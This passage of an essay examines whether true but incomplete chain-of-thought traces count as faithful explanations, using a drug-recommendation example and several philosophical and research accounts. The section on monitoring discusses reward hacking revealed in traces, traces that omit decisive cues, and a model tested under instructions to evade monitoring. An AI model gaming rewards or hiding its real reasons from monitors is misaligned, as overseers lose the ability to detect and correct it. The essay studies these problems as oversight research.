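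Limiting R to scientifically respectable factors also doesn't prevent omissions. Medical facts are scientifically respectable, so a software company could say that its traces are answers to requests for medical reasons, and that trace 2 is therefore a full answer. The doctor could object that this wasn't the question asked. Van Fraassen's theory clarifies their disagreement, but it doesn't settle which question the company ought to answer.

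### Four requirements for a trace

Barez and colleagues drew up their standard specifically for reasoning traces. It has four parts:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step must matter to the answer. If someone can replace a statement with its negation and still get the same answer, the statement was irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning. Suppose someone adds the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question about the triangle's perimeter. If the model copies this line and answers 32 without mentioning the hint, the steps it wrote aren't the real basis for its answer.
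- **Completeness.** The trace must disclose all the critical causal aspects, though not every computation.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning must meet the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law.

Barez and colleagues call these requirements jointly necessary, but they are also less strict about soundness, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Either way, a trace's soundness has no bearing on whether it leaves out a cause.

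Traces 2 and 3 fail the completeness requirement. Trace 3 also fails causal dependence, because the patient's age didn't lead the model to C. Trace 1 is complete but might still fail causal relevance, because the model could use the kidney result in the prompt even if the one in the trace were false. Failing Trace 1 for this reason is a drawback for readers who want an accurate report and don't mind whether the model used the text.

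It is unclear what makes a causal aspect critical. Barez and colleagues also say that a trace should identify "all causally important factors", but "important" is no clearer.

We could call a factor critical if removing it lowers the probability of the answer by at least a set threshold. But removing C from the list of options has a larger effect than removing the note, so any threshold that made the note critical would make the list critical too. With a threshold of 0.80, only the list would be critical, and a trace containing only the fact that C was an option would be complete.

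A more promising definition would call a factor critical if leaving it out would lead readers to make wrong predictions about what the model will do, since the purpose of completeness is to let people rely on the trace for those predictions. Trace 2 would mislead a doctor who wanted to know what the model would output without the consultant's note. It would do less harm to a doctor who planned to use the same note with every patient and only wanted to know whether the model responds to kidney results.

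Whether a factor is critical therefore depends on which predictions the reader needs to make. Decisive causes have the same problem, since they depend on the question the reader is asking. The completeness requirement can still be useful, but only after someone has said what the reader will use the trace for.

Barez and colleagues also describe a weaker standard. They call a trace "causal" if its steps correspond to activations that measurably affect later steps and the answer, even if the trace leaves out other important pathways. They say such a trace isn't necessarily faithful but offers "partial transparency". Trace 2 could meet this standard.

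### Why not demand everything?

Barez and colleagues say that a trace can work as an idealised causal model of the computation. They cite Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), which defends explanations that simplify and even distort what they explain.

Fleisher's main example is LIME, a tool that explains a single decision made by a complicated model. LIME makes many altered copies of the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to these outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Critics call the resulting explanation a rationalisation, because the simple model works differently from the complicated one and sometimes makes different predictions.

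Fleisher replies that successful scientific models have the same two features. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they didn't interact. They do, and the law is inaccurate under some conditions, but students who learn it still gain some understanding of gases. Simplifying makes a model easier to grasp. It can also show what makes no difference, an idea Fleisher takes partly from Strevens, and it can set aside some real causal patterns so people can concentrate on others.

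This is a good argument for leaving out the patient's age, which has an influence of only 0.01, but leaving out the note means treating an influence of 0.75 as zero. A researcher interested only in how the model responds to kidney results might have a good reason to do that. But flagging works because competent users of the gas law know that molecules interact and can see that the law ignores this on purpose, while a doctor who reads trace 2 may not know that it ignores anything.

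We can build a simple linear model of the drug case in the spirit of LIME. Let n be 1 if the prompt contains the note, k be 1 if the kidney result is abnormal, and a be 1 if the patient has the original age, with each being 0 otherwise. Then the formula

$$P(C) = -0.46 + 0.75n + 0.55k + 0.01a$$

gives the right probability for all four versions of the prompt that we started with. It also says that without the note, and with a normal kidney result, the probability of C would be −0.45, which is impossible. So the formula is false as a general description of the model. But it would tell the doctor that the note had a large effect, which trace 2 doesn't do, even though nothing in trace 2 is false. A rule that only forbids false statements would prefer trace 2, and for this doctor that is the wrong choice.

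Fleisher doesn't think that every simplification is acceptable. If a bank tells people that it refused them a loan because their income was too low, the decision must have been based on income. Otherwise, the bank has failed to respect their right to an explanation. Fleisher doesn't discuss a refusal based partly on income and partly on something the bank would rather not mention, which would be the closer parallel to trace 2. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also starts from the point that science doesn't require strict fidelity to the truth, but sets out to distinguish idealizations from deceptive explanations.

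### The verdicts compared

| Account | Trace 1: kidney result and note | Trace 2: kidney result | Trace 3: age | Does it forbid leaving out the note? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Explains | Explains, perhaps badly | False | No |
| Woodward | Explains | Explains | Fails | No |
| Humphreys | True | True but incomplete, if the kidney result has an effect without the note | False, unless the effect of 0.01 is real | Not in general |
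| Strevens | Explains | Not enough | Cites nothing that made a difference | Yes, unless the note counts as background |
| Van Fraassen | Depends on the question | Depends on the question | Depends on the question | Only if the question calls for it |
| Barez and colleagues | Complete, but may fail causal relevance | Incomplete | Incomplete, and the answer did not depend on it | Yes, if the note is critical |

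Nearly all of these accounts rule out trace 3 because it presents something as a cause that wasn't one. They differ much more on trace 2. Woodward and Humphreys are stricter than Lewis about what counts as explanatory information, but that doesn't help with omissions, because a trace can meet their standards and still leave out the largest influence on the answer.

Only Strevens's account and the completeness requirement can rule out trace 2 even if nobody asks the right question. Both still require someone to decide what counts as background or which aspects are critical, and the facts about the model alone don't settle this. I would doubt any claim that a definition of explanation avoids this decision.

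### Checking a trace without already knowing the causes

Nobody can apply any of these standards just by reading the trace. Someone who can run the model can test for the causes without knowing them in advance, but some standards require more testing than others.

Checking that every factor named in a trace is a cause takes one comparison per factor. To check that no major cause is missing, the tester has to try everything not named in the trace. If the prompt contains 20 separate facts, the tester needs 20 altered versions, plus 190 more to catch pairs of facts in which one acts as a backup for the other. With 100 runs on each version and on the original prompt, the total is 21,100 runs.

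A hundred runs per version would easily reveal an effect as large as the note's. A developer or a large hospital could do this for a sample of prompts, but a doctor couldn't do it for each patient. The search would also miss any influence the tester hadn't separated out as a fact in the prompt, such as a habit the model picked up in training.

Looking inside the model also takes a lot of resources, so Barez and colleagues suggest using it to train a verifier that needs fewer. This second model would learn to tell causal traces from plausible ones whose steps didn't contribute to the answer. It might catch trace 3, but it would be much less useful for trace 2. Without the note, the model still answers C one time in ten, and one of those runs could produce the same words as trace 2, with no note to leave out. A verifier given only the text couldn't tell the two cases apart, and one also given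 the prompt would still need to find out whether the note had made any difference.

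## For which uses is a true but partial trace enough?

Lewis says that an explanation can be true without giving its recipient the kind of information they most want. Whether trace 2 is good enough therefore depends on what its reader is trying to do. They might want to catch a model misbehaving, predict what it will do in a different case, contest a decision, or learn about the subject.

### Noticing misbehaviour

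Suppose a hospital has told its model not to defer to senior staff, and someone monitors the traces for violations. If a trace includes the words "the consultant prefers C, so I will choose C", the monitor has found a violation, even though the trace leaves out the kidney result. Lewis's low threshold suits this use because one true statement about the causes can be enough.

Barez and colleagues accept that traces can be useful in this way as long as the model states some of its intentions. They cite *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Melody Guan and colleagues, among other studies in support. They also describe the view that models need written steps to solve hard problems. Some misbehaviour takes planning, so the plan may have to appear in the trace. In one study they cite, traces revealed that models were reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the intended task.

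But the revealing statement has to be true. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to explain its own behaviour, then asked it why it had given certain answers. Its replies attributed the answer to the user's stated opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had changed the answer, and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. These were replies to a later question, not traces, but a trace that cited the opinion about as often whether or not it had changed the answer would be useless to a monitor too.

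A good measure of monitoring therefore has to count false alarms as well as missed cases. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}.$$

TPR is the share of cue-driven answers that the monitor detects, and FPR is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores zero.

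Hase and Potts trained models to write traces from which another model could predict their answers to altered prompts. On a set of logic questions, this training raised a monitor's detection rate for cue-driven answers from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The model they trained, GPT-OSS-120B, disclosed the cues without needing longer traces, as its average trace in a test on academic questions went from 137 words to 133.

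The training worked much less well for cues against an answer. For another model, Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% when the cue favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% when it was against one. A model trained this way might report following a note in favour of drug C but not a note against drug B.

If the trace doesn't mention the note, as in trace 2, the monitor's failure to find anything doesn't clear the model. Scoring the trace for completeness may not help either. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has graders score coverage from 0 to 4 according to whether a trace contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its output. A grader who thought the kidney result was reason enough for C could give trace 2 full marks.

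The value of monitoring can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show how often Astra's traces hide misbehaviour in ordinary use. But a hospital that had tested its monitor on Sol would need to retest it before relying on it for Astra.

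### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability is how accurately someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the predictor sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor also sees the model's output, then predicts what the model will do with an altered input.

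Researchers often use language models as the predictors, but according to the paper, these models can answer without using the explanation. A correct prediction therefore doesn't show that the explanation helped. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) addresses this by having the predictor answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it.

We can run this test on the drug case. Suppose the predictor has to say whether the model will still answer C after one change to the prompt. Without a trace, the predictor expects C every time. With a trace, the predictor expects the model to abandon C if the change affects something the trace cites, and to keep C otherwise. The chances of a correct prediction are:

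| Change to the prompt | No trace | Trace 1 (kidney result and note) | Trace 2 (kidney result) | Trace 3 (age) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal kidney result | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| No consultant's note | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Different age | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

A reader of Trace 2 will make the right prediction when the kidney result changes. But when the note is removed, the reader will still expect C and will be wrong nine times out of ten.

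Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn such averages into a score called normalized simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

This score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. In the drug case it is 0.68 for trace 1, 0.23 for trace 2 and −0.39 for trace 3. The negative score means that a reader of trace 3 would do better with no trace. Trace 1 scores below 1 because the model's answers are partly random, so no explanation could make them fully predictable.

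The 0.23 for trace 2 is an average of one large improvement and two cases with no improvement. Like any score based on what-if questions, it also depends on which changes the tester tries.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, using 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in one or two features. The explanations helped predict the behaviour of every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. Most of the tests used explanations written for users, but tests of reasoning traces led to the same conclusion.

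These gains don't show that the explanations accurately reported causes. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain was nearly as large. For the Qwen 3 family, it fell only from 34.2% to 31.2%. So most of the benefit seems to come from seeing a plausible case for the answer. The small remaining difference is better evidence that models know something about their own decisions.

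Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Traces, which the model wrote before answering, helped about as much as explanations it wrote afterward. For the weaker of two model judges, traces raised accuracy by 30.2 percentage points and later explanations by 31.5. For the stronger judge, the figures were 14.9 and 15.6. The explained models were older ones, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that wrote traces when prompted to.

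Explanations may help less when a model does something unexpected, which is when people most need them. Karvonen and colleagues searched responses to real users' prompts for odd behaviour, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less. By that rule, removing the note or the abnormal kidney result changes the model's choice of C, and altering the age doesn't.

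When asked to explain such behaviour, two Qwen models gave explanations that didn't help other models predict which edits would change it. Three tools that read a model's activations didn't help either.

The team also found examples in reasoning traces. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and wrote in its trace that the show was a big hit. The show was also first in the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Fame may have played some part, as the kidney result did in trace 2, but a reader of the trace wouldn't have expected the order of the list to matter so much.

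Another prompt asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 responses, the model described the peace-seeking Wilson of real history. In most of the traces, it planned the story's geopolitics without mentioning how it would portray him. When the researchers gave the character a fictional name, the peace-seeking description appeared in only 3 of 30 responses. Those earlier traces might be accurate about the geopolitics, but nobody could have used them to predict the effect of the name.

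A trace can be much more helpful if it includes the answer the model would otherwise have given. In an example from Hase and Potts, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and says she thinks it wasn't. After its training, the model wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but that it would adjust its response to match her opinion. A reader can then predict how the model would answer if she hadn't stated her opinion.

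It is much harder to train models to be this informative about everything. The same method improved detection of planted cues by 35 points, but prediction across more general changes to the questions by only 2.

### Contesting a decision

Suppose the patient prefers drug B and wants to contest the model's recommendation of C. The patient could argue that one of the causes of the recommendation was false information, perhaps because the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, or that the model gave something too much weight.

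Trace 2 lets the patient make these arguments only about the kidney result. The patient might pay for a second blood test, which confirms the first, and then give up. Nobody would ask whether the consultant had examined the patient or seen the latest results before writing the note.

Omissions do the most harm to a patient, who has few ways to make up for them. A monitor can read many traces, and a researcher can edit the prompt, but the patient may have only one decision and one trace. Barez and colleagues raise a similar worry about law, where a model could write plausible legal reasoning that masks a bias it learned in training.

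Trace 2 has some value to the patient. If an abnormal kidney result is a poor reason to prefer C to B, the patient can successfully challenge the recommendation without knowing what else influenced the model. The trace is less useful when the stated reason justifies the recommendation but would not have led the model to make it on its own.

An explanation can also lead someone to contest the wrong thing. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. Someone who objected to the original decision might have argued against the principle rather than against the model's different treatment of men and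 women.

For each model tested, between about 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five of the models making predictions. When the task was to predict people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made an explanation more likely to mislead all five, but changing their sex, race or age didn't. Mayne and colleagues think most of these failures reflect the difficulty of describing how the model weighs relevant facts, not an attempt to hide social bias.

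That is somewhat reassuring about the models in general. But their measure is an average, which they say may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. That limitation also matters to a patient, who needs to know what caused one particular recommendation.

### Learning the subject

A medical student might read the same trace to learn when to prescribe drug C. The student wants to know why C suits this patient, which is a medical question rather than a request to explain an event. So the trace needs to be medically sound, but it needn't report what caused the model's output.

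For this purpose, trace 2 may be as good as trace 1, since the student learns little about the drug from knowing that a consultant favours C. Even trace 3 could help, because its claims about the patient's age are medically correct.

Barez and colleagues give an example of a trace that is a "useful proxy". A model might reach the right diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explain it with textbook medical knowledge. The explanation helps doctors understand and check the diagnosis, even though it doesn't describe how the model reached it.

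They warn that this could lead doctors to trust the model too much, and could hide systematic errors that are apparent only from how the model actually reached its answers. Suppose all the similar training cases involved adults. The model's textbook explanation might be good for an adult patient, but a doctor couldn't tell from it that the model might be unreliable for a child. A doctor can learn from the explanation without taking it as evidence that the model will apply the same knowledge to the next patient.

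Omissions can matter to a student too, but in a different way. If drug B works just as well for patients with poor kidneys, a trace that doesn't mention this is a poor lesson in choosing between the drugs. The consultant's note could cause that omission by influencing what the model writes, so a hidden cause can make a trace less educational even for a student who doesn't care how the model works.

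Students also have to check that the conclusion follows. Karvonen and colleagues found that when Gemma-3-27B explained a short piece of code, it usually did the arithmetic correctly but then gave the range of results as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The labels "max" and "min" in the code seem to have caused the error, which appeared in 26 of 30 responses with those labels and only 1 of 30 with neutral ones. A student could catch this error by redoing the arithmetic, without knowing what caused it.

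### What to tell the reader besides the trace

Barez and colleagues recommend that, in critical fields, explanations based on traces always come with test results, but they don't say which tests to run. The choice should depend on what the reader will use the trace for.

A monitor needs the disclosure rate for the kind of cause at issue, rather than an average over all kinds. In the drug case, that cause is a senior colleague's opinion. The monitor also needs to know how often traces cite such an opinion when it had no effect. Both figures should come from the same version of the model, with the opinion presented in the same way.

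Someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour should know which changes the testers tried. Accurate predictions about what the model does when test results are altered give little reason to trust predictions about what it does when a colleague's note is removed. A student mostly needs a reliable source to check the medical content against.

A patient who wants to contest the recommendation needs more than general rates. The hospital could give the patient a list of everything in the model's input, which would at least reveal that there was a note. It could also remove the note and run the prompt again. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a model can run such a test instead of trying to predict the result. In ten runs without the note, the model would answer C about once, and the patient would know what to contest.
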